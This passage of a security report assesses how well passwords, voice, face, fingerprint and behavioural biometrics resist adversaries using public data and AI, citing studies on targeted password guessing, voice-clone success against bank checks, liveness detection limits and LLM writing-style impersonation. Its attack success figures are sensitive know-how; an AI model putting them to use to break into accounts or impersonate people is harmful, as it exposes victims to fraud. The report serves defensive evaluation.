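The drop from 73% in 2016 to 25.4% in 2026 does not mean that guessing has become less effective, because the studies used different collections of passwords and Li and Wang counted only cases in which the user's two passwords differed. They cite earlier research in which 20% to 59% of people reused a password exactly, which lets an attacker who has the old password log in on the first try. Another 21% to 33% made small changes, often to satisfy a website's rules about length or character types.

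Comparisons on the same data show that password-guessing programs have steadily improved. Zou and colleagues' language model guessed 15% to 46% more passwords from personal details than the best earlier program. Li and Wang's program outperformed two leading predecessors by an average of 18%, and Tang and colleagues' outperformed four others by an average of 44%. These gains are relative, so an 18% improvement on a 20% success rate would raise it to 23.6%.

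General knowledge of language helps a model guess passwords, but the model also needs training on real ones. *PassGPT+* (2026) found that training a pretrained language model on passwords worked much better than training on passwords alone. In *When Intelligence Fails* (2025), three small models with no password training struggled to guess passwords from details such as names, birth dates and hobbies. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what the best AI could now do.

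The successful programs also had little personal information compared with what many people reveal online. Tang and colleagues found that a username, name and birthday gave useful clues beyond those in an email address. A capable AI system could also find a person's childhood street, the football club they support and their children's names. The measured success rates are therefore lower bounds on what an adversary with full access to public data could achieve, though nobody has measured how much higher that adversary's rates would be.

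Password strength meters can miss the danger of passwords that resemble facts about the user. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *Social data puts user passwords at risk in unexpected ways*, several meters rated such passwords as strong because they looked complicated. Tang and colleagues built a meter that takes these facts into account.

### Online and offline guessing

A service can limit online guessing by counting failures, slowing further attempts or locking the account. *Pass2Edit*, another study of password guessing, cites a finding that 65% of top websites used such protections.

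Limits on attempts work well for random codes but much less well for passwords, because an attacker can try the most likely passwords first. In the 2016 research, an attacker with personal details such as a name and birthday guessed about 20% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 attempts, 25% within 1,000 and 50% within a million, according to the blog Ride the Lightning. Lowering the limit from 1,000 guesses to 100 therefore protects only about one more user in twenty. At the time, NIST's guidelines allowed 100 attempts in 30 days (Lancaster University, 2016). The current guidelines generally allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts.

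An attacker who has stolen the file of scrambled passwords can guess offline without such a limit, and the service can only make guessing take more computation. Temoshok and colleagues require the service to combine each password with a salt, a value of at least 32 bits that it stores beside the result. Two users with the same password have different entries in the file, so an attacker has to work on each one separately. The scrambling function must also be deliberately slow.

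Slow scrambling does little to protect a password near the top of the attacker's list. If each guess took a second on one machine, 100 guesses would take less than two minutes and a million would take about 12 days. Temoshok and colleagues therefore recommend a further step that uses a secret key, which the service stores apart from the password file, preferably in protected hardware. A thief who has only the file then cannot test guesses, even against a weak password.

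### The current rules

The 2025 NIST guidelines prohibit services from prompting users to use security questions when they choose passwords. The guidelines also recognise four general methods of account recovery, and security questions are not among them.

A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only authenticator, or eight if the service also requires a second factor. Services must not require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols, and must not make users change their passwords periodically. They must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

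Services must also reject any password on a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones. The list may include passwords from earlier breaches, dictionary words, and terms related to the service or the username. Temoshok and colleagues see little benefit in a huge blocklist, because the limit on failed attempts already restricts an online attacker to a small number of guesses.

That reasoning works best against an attacker who tries the same common passwords on everyone. Someone who has studied the user will try guesses such as relatives' names or variations on the user's old passwords, and a general blocklist will miss many of these. The length requirement has the same weakness, since a child's full name and date of birth can easily exceed 15 characters.

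### Words drawn at random

A password can withstand any amount of research about its owner if chance alone determines it. One method is to draw words from a list of 7,776, a convenient length because five rolls of a die have exactly that many outcomes. If every word is equally likely on each draw, six words give

log₂(7,776⁶) = 6 × log₂(7,776) ≈ 77.5 bits

This assumes that the adversary has the word list and knows that the user drew six words from it. Public data contains no information about the dice rolls that selected those words.

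About 2.2 × 10²³ phrases are possible. If an attacker stole the password file and could test 100 billion guesses per second, with no secret key to stop them, trying every phrase would take about 70,000 years, and finding the right one would take half that on average. With four words, trying every phrase would take only about ten hours. Four words would still be enough against online guessing, since 100 attempts would have less than one chance in 30 trillion of success. The additional words protect against theft of the password file.

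The phrase loses some of this strength if the user interferes with the draw. If the user generates 16 phrases and keeps a favourite, an adversary who knows the user's taste perfectly could find the likeliest phrase at most 16 times as probable as before. The phrase then loses at most 4 bits, leaving at least 73.5. Putting the six words into a more memorable order can remove up to 9.5 bits, because six different words have 720 possible orders. Both losses are tolerable, but choosing the words oneself is much more dangerous. A song lyric or a list of favourite places may also have six words, but an adversary who knows the user's tastes might need only a few thousand guesses, and nobody can calculate a reliable minimum for its strength.

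A phrase of six random words nearly always meets the 15-character requirement. It also passes a blocklist of dictionary words, because Temoshok and colleagues require services to compare the whole password with the list, not each word separately.

People have too many accounts to memorise a different phrase for each. Li and Wang cite estimates of 80 to 107 accounts for the average user. A password manager can generate and store a separate random password for each account, so that a leak from one service reveals nothing about the passwords for the others. The user needs to remember only the phrase that unlocks the manager. NIST's guidelines require services to allow password managers.

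Machine-generated passwords have also done well in tests. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which language models generated 25,000 strong passwords for 100 volunteers, and a targeted guessing program guessed only 22 of the passwords. A better program might guess more, because a language model, unlike a proper random draw, may favour some patterns.

Choosing a password at random protects it from guessing, but the user can still give it away. If a convincing message leads them to an impostor's login page and they type in all six words, the attacker has the password, and its 77.5 bits of entropy no longer protect the account. Personal details gathered from public data can make such a message more convincing. Temoshok and colleagues classify all passwords as not phishing-resistant, however long or random, because the user proves knowledge of the secret by revealing it.

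## Voice, face and fingerprint recognition

A biometric check doesn't require the user to remember anything, and a good system rarely confuses two strangers' voices, faces or fingerprints. But the adversary can find the user's face in a photograph or hear their voice in an interview, so the check is secure only if the trait is hard to copy.

### How the system decides

A camera, microphone or fingerprint reader captures a sample. Software extracts its features, which are measurements that differ a lot between people but little between two samples from the same person. For a fingerprint, the features usually include the places where ridges end or fork. Modern face and voice systems use a neural network that turns each sample into a long list of numbers. At enrolment, the system stores the features as a template. At login, it extracts features from a fresh sample, scores their similarity to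 the template, and accepts the claimant if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

A common score for voices and faces is cosine similarity. If x is the list of numbers in the template and y is the list from the new sample, then

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The score is 1 if the two lists are proportional and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Two samples from one person hardly ever score exactly 1, because a cold, a new microphone or a noisy room changes the score. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.6 to 0.8 for two recordings of the same speaker.

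The threshold determines how often the system makes each of two errors:

false match rate = P(score ≥ threshold | someone else, who makes no effort to imitate the user)

false non-match rate = P(score < threshold | the user)

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Designers usually favour a low false match rate because a wrongly rejected user can try again. Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 for every demographic group and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%.

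Neither the false match rate nor the false non-match rate measures how well a system resists imitation. Testers measure the false match rate by comparing samples from different people who are all behaving normally, whereas an imitator is trying to get a high score. The better the copy, the closer its scores are to the user's own, and a perfect copy would get the same scores. A system that rejects the user less than 5% of the time would therefore accept a perfect copy more than 95% of the time, even if its false match rate is one in a billion. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the system would then reject the user as often as the copy. The system has to look for signs that the sample is a copy, or require something besides the trait.

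### Cloned voices

People leave recordings of their voices in podcasts, videos and interviews. Voice recognition software has always coped well with human impressionists, according to *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023). Cloning software is much more dangerous. In 2023 it needed about 15 minutes of the target's speech for a good result. Hong and colleagues list current programs that need between 30 seconds and 30 minutes.

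Kassis and Hengartner studied the strictest kind of voice check then in use, in which a caller must pass three programs. The first compares the voice with the stored voiceprint. The second, called the countermeasure, checks whether a person or a machine produced the speech. The third transcribes the speech to confirm that the caller said a random phrase the system had just requested, which stops anyone from replaying an old recording. They tested 14 countermeasures, five voice matchers and two transcription services. Their fake speech passed the full check up to 99% of the time within six attempts.

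The 99% figure applies to the weaker systems. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, a single four-second attack on the voice check in Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, worked 10% of the time. The success rate passed 40% in less than 30 seconds. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since five independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 41% chance of at least one success. Kassis and Hengartner concluded that countermeasures had learned to rely on cues that are easy to identify and forge. Combining several extra defences made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

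Amazon has since withdrawn that voice check, though not Amazon Connect. Outsiders can't easily test competing products. According to *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), major providers had restricted or prohibited academic tests of their voice-matching services by early 2025, and an official request for permission failed. Recent public evidence therefore comes mostly from systems that researchers build themselves.

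In a 2026 test, Hong and colleagues defeated systems that their abstract calls commercial, but they had trained the voice matcher themselves, using a published design. They set its threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, the rate NIST requires. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of real speech from each person.

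| Speech | Average similarity to the real speaker | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First text-to-speech program | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Second text-to-speech program | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| Program that converts one voice into another | 0.558 | 43.1% |

The matcher accepted clones at about 4,300 to 8,300 times its false match rate. It had no countermeasure against clones, so these figures overstate the risk to a system with a good one. They also come from a single matcher, so they don't show how often any particular bank would accept a clone. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) covers a wider range of research and also concludes that cloned speech can get past automated checks.

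In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl reports testing a clone of her own voice on her two British banks, Santander and Halifax, in November 2024. An expert had made the clone from a radio interview. Both banks accepted it when it spoke the phrase "my voice is my password", even when she played it through an ordinary iPad speaker. She was calling from her registered phone number, so a criminal would also have needed her phone. The test shows that a clone can pass a bank's voice check, but one customer is too few to estimate how often that would happen.

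Both banks replied that voice recognition was more secure than checks based on personal knowledge. That may well be true, but it is a low standard, because criminals passed the US tax agency's knowledge checks more than half the time. Santander added that it had seen no fraud resulting from its voice system.

### Faces and fingerprints

A face is even easier to find than a voice, because most people appear in photographs online. Temoshok and colleagues point out that a high-resolution camera can also capture an iris pattern. Fingerprints are harder to collect from the internet, but photographs sometimes show them. In 2014 Jan Krissler, a German security researcher, said he had recreated a fingerprint of Germany's defence minister from press photographs.

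A leaked template can also help an impostor. Services can scramble passwords before storing them because the user types the same characters each time. Two samples of one finger always differ slightly, and ordinary scrambling would produce unrelated results, so the system needs a template that allows approximate comparison. The template has to contain whatever the matcher uses to recognise the user, so an input with similar features will pass even if it wouldn't convince a person. Researchers have rebuilt face and fingerprint images from templates closely enough for matching software to accept them.

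Some systems transform biometric features before storing them, so that the organisation can cancel a stolen template and make a different one from the same finger. Temoshok and colleagues say that few such products are available. Cancelling a template also does not stop an adversary from copying the trait from photographs, and the user cannot replace the trait itself.

How often a system accepts a copy depends on both the copy and the system's sensor. An ordinary camera records a flat image, whereas some phones project infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape. A system with an ordinary camera might accept a printed photograph that such a phone always rejects. A single acceptance rate for face recognition would therefore mean little, and an organisation choosing a product needs results from tests of that product against good copies.

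### Detecting copies and false data

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a copy, such as a mask, a photo or a recording. Detection methods, often called liveness detection, look for signs such as the flatness of a screen or the texture of a silicone finger. NIST's guidelines require presentation-attack detection for faces and recommend it for fingerprints and irises. They also recommend that testing show a system accepts fewer than 7% of impostors' attacks.

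A 7% acceptance rate is much weaker than it may sound. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 52%

For ten people who make no effort to imitate the user, at a false match rate of one in 10,000, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The guidelines allow ten consecutive failures before the system must slow down, provided it has adequate presentation-attack detection. After that, it must wait at least 30 seconds before each attempt and disable the biometric after 100 failures. The minimum delays total only 45 minutes, and if each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 99.9% of the time. This calculation is a good reason for an organisation to set lower limits, which it is free to do.

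Real attempts are not independent. A mask with the wrong depth may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The 7% figure is also based on the copies testers used, and an adversary with superhuman skill at imitation could presumably make better ones.

Detectors for fake speech have this problem with unfamiliar copies. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. Hong and colleagues' best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three programs that had also supplied its training data, but 24.84% on speech from eight other programs. At the threshold for the second result, the detector would accept about a quarter of the fakes and reject about a quarter of genuine customers. The second test used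 only 326 recordings, so its result is imprecise, but a thirtyfold increase is too large to be due to chance.

If a bank combined this detector with the voice matcher from the same study, and their errors were independent, the two together would accept about 11% to 21% of clones, because the matcher accepts 43% to 83% and the detector misses a quarter. That is well above 7%, and the bank would also reject a quarter of its real customers.

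Background noise is an easier weakness to fix. It raised the detector's equal error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought the rate down to 2.55%. Noise is predictable enough for developers to imitate in training, but they can't imitate the output of a cloning program that doesn't exist yet.

A perfect score in a certification test is also limited evidence. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that voice software from Veridas passed a level 1 test, which covers simple attacks and required the software to block every one. Even for those attacks, a detector that stops 100 out of 100 could have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

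In an injection attack, the adversary feeds false data into the system behind the sensor, so there is no mask or screen for a liveness check to detect. The main defence is to authenticate the equipment. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that the verifier check whether the sensor is trustworthy, for example by recognising a known device or by using attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying itself and its software. If a central server makes the comparison, the system must authenticate the sensor or the user's device before capturing the biometric, and protect its connection to the server.

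The guidelines set no target error rate for detecting injection, and a single rate would be hard to define. A signed statement from a camera is reliable, however realistic the fake face, as long as nobody has extracted the signing key or taken control of the device. But a system that looks for injection only in the picture has the same weakness as the speech detector, because newer fakes may lack the signs it has learned to look for.

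On an ordinary phone call, the bank has no sensor to authenticate, so it must judge from the sound alone whether a person is speaking. NIST prohibits voice comparison, even as one factor among several.

### Has AI defeated the voiceprint?

On July 22, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified to learn that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. "AI has fully defeated that," he said (*Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’*, Fortune, 2025). He expected video to follow, predicting that a fake video call would soon be "indistinguishable from reality" (Lichtenberg, *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, 2025).

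Altman also made the much broader claim that AI had defeated most of the ways people authenticate, including taking a selfie or waving at a camera. In the version that the security company ThreatDown quotes, he made an exception for passwords. That exception is generous, because guessing programs often crack passwords that people choose.

Altman had a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID. World ID scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice, then gives them a digital identity. Altman and Alex Blania, who runs the company, promoted the technology at a 2025 event covered by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Blania said it would matter only if many people used it.

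Biometric Update's *Altman denounces voice, face biometrics, prophecies ‘intelligence too cheap to meter’* accused Altman of stirring up fear of fraud to sell his own solution. It is fair to point out the conflict of interest, but doing so doesn't address his claim about voiceprints. Kassis and Hengartner, who had no rival identity product to sell, had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier.

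ValidSoft, which sells voice recognition, conceded in *AI Voice Fraud Is Real* (2025), published three days after the speech, that voice biometrics "as we knew them" were broken and outdated. But it maintained that newer products, including its own, could detect deepfakes and confirm the speaker's identity. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab has likewise told its customers that deepfakes may fool the human ear but not its voice system.

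Both sides therefore agree that matching a voice isn't enough, but they disagree about whether detectors can keep up with cloning. The companies' own figures suggest that new cloning programs are a problem. In a statement to the US Senate before Altman's speech, Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of the voice-security company Pindrop, claimed that its detector was over 99% accurate at detecting deepfakes overall and 90% accurate for programs it had never encountered. If the second figure means that the detector catches 90% of such fakes, it misses one in ten. That miss rate would be much better than that of the detector in Hong and colleagues' test, but still worse than NIST's 7% target for other biometrics.

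Altman was right about a voiceprint used on its own, although "fully defeated" overstates the results, since even an undefended matcher rejected 17% to 57% of the clones in the 2026 test. Those rejections give a bank little protection because an attacker can call again. His remark about selfies is harder to assess because it covers both a webcam alone and a phone with a depth sensor and protected hardware.

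By April 2026, the trade press seemed less confident in voice biometrics. Biometric Update's *Voice AI expands attack surface for speaker biometrics as APIs proliferate* described how cheap new speech services were making voice cloning easier and raised the question of whether voice authentication was worth the risk.

### What banks use now

Many banks still use voice recognition. Bank of Scotland's undated web page *Voice ID* offers it to customers who phone the bank. The page compares a voice to a fingerprint and concludes that "only you will be able to access your bank account information". That doesn't follow, because uniqueness makes an accidental match with a stranger unlikely but doesn't make a voice hard to clone.

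In the US, Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* describes a similar service for most customers. The bank builds the voiceprint while a customer talks to an employee, and can ask fewer security questions on later calls. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* says clients can identify themselves with the phrase "At Schwab, my voice is my password", though the firm may require a PIN for riskier transactions.

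Banks differ in what they require besides a voice match. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* replaces the telephone-banking password and recognises customers as soon as they start talking. Wells Fargo told the public broadcaster KQED that it always pairs voice verification with other checks. NatWest uses voice or face recognition for account access. Identity Week reports that in May 2026 the bank changed its legal basis for processing this data from customers' consent to its own "legitimate interests" under data protection law.

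The most common response to deepfakes has been to add checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports a survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for such attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. An adviser at the research firm Datos Insights described banks combining voice with a PIN or security question, along with liveness detection.

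Adding a security question to a voice check does little against an adversary who studies public data, because one long interview may supply both the voice and the answer. A random PIN is a better addition, and a key stored in the customer's phone is better still. Mobile ID World's *JPMorgan Chase Enhances Mobile Banking Security with Anti-Deepfake Measures and Passkeys* reports that the bank has added passkeys, which are cryptographic login keys that replace a password, to its mobile app.

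In October 2024, New York's financial regulator encouraged the companies it supervises to use digital certificates or physical security keys instead of authentication by voice, video or text-message codes, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). This guidance leaves the companies some choice.

Several large technology companies have withdrawn from voice recognition, though not necessarily because of voice cloning. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its voice check in May 2025, and AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives May 20, 2026 as the end of support. A consultant quoted by Biometric Update blamed a lack of investment and expertise. Microsoft announced in *What is speaker recognition?* that it would close one of its services in September 2025. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*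 cites a small market, high costs and privacy laws as reasons.

Microsoft has not entirely abandoned voice authentication. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice from August, announced a new feature, planned for September 15, that lets callers authenticate by voice.

### Unlocking a key on the user's own device

When someone logs in to a bank's app with a fingerprint, the bank often never receives the fingerprint. Instead, the bank sends the phone a fresh random message. The phone scans the user's finger and compares the scan with a template stored on the device. A match permits the phone to sign the message with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key it recorded at enrolment.

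A perfect copy of a user's fingerprint is useless to an adversary on another continent, because the bank doesn't check fingerprints and accepts only a cryptographic signature from the user's phone. To get that signature, the adversary must steal the phone or take control of it. NIST's rule that a biometric counts only alongside a physical authenticator has the same effect, because the remote login then depends on something that isn't public.

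The fingerprint still matters if someone steals the phone. A thief with a copy that the sensor accepts 7% of the time would have a 52% chance of success within ten independent attempts. But each victim requires a stolen phone and a good copy, so the attack is hard to repeat against thousands of people.

Comparing biometrics on a central system makes it easier to attack many accounts. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, someone who tried their own face against 10,000 customers' templates would have a 63% chance of matching at least one, without imitating anyone. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing biometrics on the user's device because central systems are more exposed to large-scale attacks. They also require the user to present the biometric again to log in, even if the same finger has just unlocked the phone.

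The guidelines also require a non-biometric alternative, since injuries, gloves and bad lighting can prevent a match. On a phone this is usually a PIN. A thief who knows the owner's birthday may find it easier to guess the PIN than to copy the fingerprint.

### Turning a biometric into a key

Another design, Dodis and colleagues' fuzzy extractor, generates the cryptographic key from the biometric itself, so the device doesn't have to store the key. At enrolment, the extractor takes a reading, such as the features of a fingerprint, and produces a key and some helper data that doesn't have to be secret. Later, anyone with the helper data and a reading close enough to the original can recover exactly the same key. The helper data works like an error-correcting code, removing the small differences between two readings of the same finger.

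The key is secure only if the adversary is sufficiently uncertain about w. Suppose that w has 250 bits of average min-entropy given the public traces and that the helper data removes at most 100. The final step turns the remaining uncertainty into a key that is almost indistinguishable from a random one. If ε is the largest difference from true randomness that the designers will tolerate, the key can have up to

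250 − 100 − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2 bits

With ε = 2⁻³², that gives 88 bits. The theorem holds however clever the adversary is, but the starting figure of 250 bits applies only if the adversary doesn't have a good copy of the trait.

Once the trait is public, the protection disappears. A photograph or a lifted print only has to be close enough to the enrolment reading for the error correction to work, and the procedure must tolerate fairly large differences to recognise the real user when a reading is poor. An adversary with the helper data and such a copy can therefore compute the key with certainty, and can do so on its own computer, where there is no liveness check and no limit on attempts.

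Replacing the helper data produces a different key, but an attacker can recover that one from the same photograph too. A phone that uses the fingerprint only to unlock a random key doesn't have this problem, because the key isn't derived from the finger. If someone steals the phone, the user can cancel the old key and register a new one with the same finger.

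## Typing, movement and writing style

Behavioural authentication records how someone types, moves a mouse, swipes a screen, walks or writes, builds a profile from the recordings and scores new activity against it. The check may happen once, while the user types a password, or run in the background for the whole session. Behaviour seems harder to steal than a fingerprint, which a forger can photograph and which stays the same for decades, because an impostor has to perform it. Many banks were already using typing rhythm as an extra layer of security when Negi, Sharma and colleagues (2018) wrote *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics*.

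### From keystrokes to a score

When a user types an eight-character password, the system can measure how long they hold each key and how much time passes between one key press and the next. That gives eight hold times and seven intervals. Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013), in *I can be You*, describe a method that had come top in a comparison of 14. From the samples at enrolment, it calculates the mean of each timing and the average deviation from that mean. A new attempt with timings t₁ to t₁₅ gets the score

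distance = Σⱼ |tⱼ − meanⱼ| / deviationⱼ

and passes if the distance is below a threshold. If the user holds the letter S for 100 milliseconds on average, with a deviation of 10, a press of 120 milliseconds adds 2 to the distance. For a less regular typist with a deviation of 40, the same press adds only 0.5.

A system that runs for a whole session has to work with whatever the user happens to do. Early mouse systems calculated hand-chosen features from raw movements, according to *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (2026). Newer ones learn from the sequence of movements, or draw the path as an image and apply image-recognition software. A plain drawing leaves out the speed of the movement. Gait systems often read the motion sensors in a phone or watch. Writing-style systems can turn a text into a list of numbers, much as voice systems do with a recording.

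A false acceptance occurs when the system lets an impostor in, and a false rejection occurs when it turns the legitimate user away. Researchers usually summarise a system by its equal error rate, the value at which the rates of these two errors are equal.

The equal error rate is useful for comparing systems, but few organisations would want to run a system at the threshold that produces it. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion* (2026) takes a false acceptance rate of 0.1% as the setting for a real deployment. At that setting, a system may often reject legitimate users. If the scores of users and impostors follow bell curves of equal width, a system with an equal error rate of 10% would reject the legitimate user about 70% of the time, and one with an equal error rate of 1% would do so about 6% of the time.

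Published error rates cover that whole range and more. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) reports equal error rates of 10.2% to 21.4% for one statistical method on four collections of typing data. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier work that achieved error rates below 1% on fixed text by combining several classifiers. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) describes one of the larger tests, in which a system that set a separate threshold for each of 736 people had an average false acceptance rate of 0.8% and an average false rejection rate of 1.3%. For the person with the worst results, the mean of the two rates was 18%.

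For writing style, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six programs on 2,144 pairs of Amazon reviews by the same author and 2,144 pairs by different authors, with about 700 words per review. Given one pair of each kind, the best program would pick out the same-author pair 96% of the time. On the bell-curve assumption, its equal error rate would be about 11%.

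### When the impostor tries to imitate

Most evaluations use other users as the impostors. Researchers collect samples from a group of people, compare each person's samples with everyone else's profiles, and count how often the system mistakes one person for another. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) calls this a zero-effort attack and likens it to a stranger finding a lost phone. As with faces and voices, the resulting false match rate is limited because nobody in the test was trying to behave like the user.

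Some researchers have asked people to try. Tey and colleagues recruited 84 participants to imitate another person's typing of a password, with feedback on their progress. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which one person imitated the way others walked. Its own test involved no imitation. Nine people walked in many different ways, which gave the researchers 178 gait patterns, and the attack used the closest one. Acceptance rates rose in all these tests:

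| Behaviour | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Typing an easy password (Tey and colleagues) | 24% | 63% |
| Typing a harder password (Tey and colleagues) | 20% | 42% |
| Walking, one imitator and 18 targets (earlier experiment) | 4% | 26% |
| Walking, closest of 178 recorded patterns (*Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*) | 6% to 14% | 32% to 40% |

The typing results came from imitators who had only partial information about their targets. With complete information, the 14 best imitators reached 99%, which is better evidence of what a talented person can do than of what most people can. Even the figures for untrained imitators are striking, since earlier research had reported a false acceptance rate of 5.59% for the same method with the same kinds of timing.

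Behavioural authentication on phones has done no better. In *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes*, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2016) tested three systems that recognise users by their touch, using 256 attacker-victim pairs. Attackers who had watched the victim got past the systems 84% of the time. Most of the successful attackers had watched for less than two minutes, according to *Mimicker*, a summary of the work by the same authors. In a later experiment on phone typing, *Augmented Reality-based Mimicry Attacks on Behaviour-Based Smartphone Authentication* (2018), 31 participants made over 400 attempts and succeeded in 87% of them after an average of four minutes' training.

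Imitation doesn't always work. *WACA* (2018) tested a system that recognises typing through a wearable device, and imitators who knew about the system did no better than people who made no effort to imitate. A 2017 gait study concluded that its system was resilient even when imitators got live feedback, partly because their steps became more unnatural the harder they tried. A typed password has only a handful of timings to get right, whereas a walk involves the whole body, but the gait results in the table are too high for anyone to rely on that difference.

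Machines can fake behaviour without practice. Negi and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the user's password but knew nothing about how that user typed. Using data on how other people type, their program passed the typing check for 30% to 50% of users within ten tries. With samples of other people typing the same password, it succeeded for 40% to 70%. WACA's designers found that artificial data only slightly increased attackers' success against their own system, so the result depends on the system's design. Recent proposals such as *BioMoTouch* (2026) and *LABBA* (2026) list imitation as a threat, and *LABBA* also lists AI-generated data.

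### Which behaviour is public

An imitator needs something to imitate, and these signals differ enormously in how easily an outsider can get them:

| Signal | What an outsider needs | In most people's public traces? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Posts, articles, reviews or old emails | Yes, for anyone who writes in public |
| Usual location and hours | Posts, photographs and their dates | Often |
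| Touchscreen habits | A view of the person using a phone | Rarely |
| Gait | Sensor recordings, or video for a rough idea | Video sometimes, sensor data rarely |
| Keystroke and mouse timing | A recording from a device or website, or a leaked profile | Rarely |

The most alarming typing results don't apply directly to an adversary limited to public data, because someone's blog posts show which words they prefer but not how long they hold down each key. Tey and colleagues' imitators worked from recorded keystroke timings, which an attacker would have to capture on the victim's computer or steal from a database. According to *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (2020), its attack likewise requires samples of the target's gait.

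An attacker can sometimes pass a typing check without a recording of the target's typing. In Negi and colleagues' study, attacks that used no information about the target's typing succeeded 30% to 50% of the time within ten tries, so the best single try works at least 3% to 5% of the time. The typing check therefore adds at most about 5 bits of protection for those users, less than a random two-digit code. The attack program dates from 2018, and a better one could only reduce that protection.

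### Imitating a writer

Writing style is the behaviour an adversary can study most thoroughly, and people rely on it informally whenever they decide that an email sounds like a friend. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes how Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends, who trusted them for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later identified the imitation because he put them in different grammatical positions than she did.

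Programs have sometimes been easier to fool than those linguists. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an experiment in which ordinary people read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then wrote about their own day in his style. Two of the programs tested attributed these imitations to McCarthy half the time.

Desai and colleagues showed that language models can now name many authors from a single text, but reproducing a style is harder than recognising it. Gupta and Ishihara asked six models to write reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers, using samples of their work. Gemini 3 Pro passed the style check 32.5% of the time, and the other five passed between 0% and 2.5% of the time. Gemini succeeded largely by copying. Its reviews repeated 690 to 743 sentences word for word, depending on which of two sets of instructions it followed,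 whereas comparing the reviewers' own texts with each other turned up 58 repeated sentences. The researchers had also picked reviewers with unusually consistent styles, and they found that consistent writers were easier to imitate.

Zeng and Nini got a similar result with GPT-4o, an older model, on emails, text messages and tweets. Six verification methods rejected most of its imitations. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, probably because the model used a more varied vocabulary than people do. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggled to imitate ordinary people's styles, especially in informal writing.

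These tests mostly measure what a model does when someone just asks it to imitate a person. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) used more specialised methods, and in its tests on fan fiction up to 78% of the imitations got past one verification program. Models have also improved since all these experiments, so a low pass rate for imitations from January 2026 is weak evidence that a style check is reliable at the end of that year.

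People who know the supposed writer may be easier to convince than software. In *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues had 114 participants chat for three minutes with either an acquaintance or a model posing as that acquaintance. Participants accepted the best model as the real person 44% of the time and the actual person 71% of the time. The best model given only instructions and examples, without special training, was accepted 25% of the time. All the models could draw on the person's private messages, so these results overstate what the same models could have done with public data. But the participants knew that an AI might be writing to them, while most people who open an email from a colleague don't suspect this.

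### Location, device and network

Many services also compare the circumstances of a login, such as its apparent location, network address, browser and time of day, with the user's earlier logins, and ask for more proof if something looks unusual. This stops many careless attackers. But an adversary who has read the user's posts knows which city and hours would look normal, and thousands of people may share the user's combination of browser and phone model.

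A remembered device can be much better evidence than a familiar location, depending on how the service remembers it. An adversary could guess a description such as "a recent iPhone in Leeds", but not a long random value that the service stored in the browser at an earlier login. Malicious software might steal that value, while a private key in the device's hardware is harder to steal. The random value and the key rely on randomness and cryptography rather than on knowledge of the user's habits.

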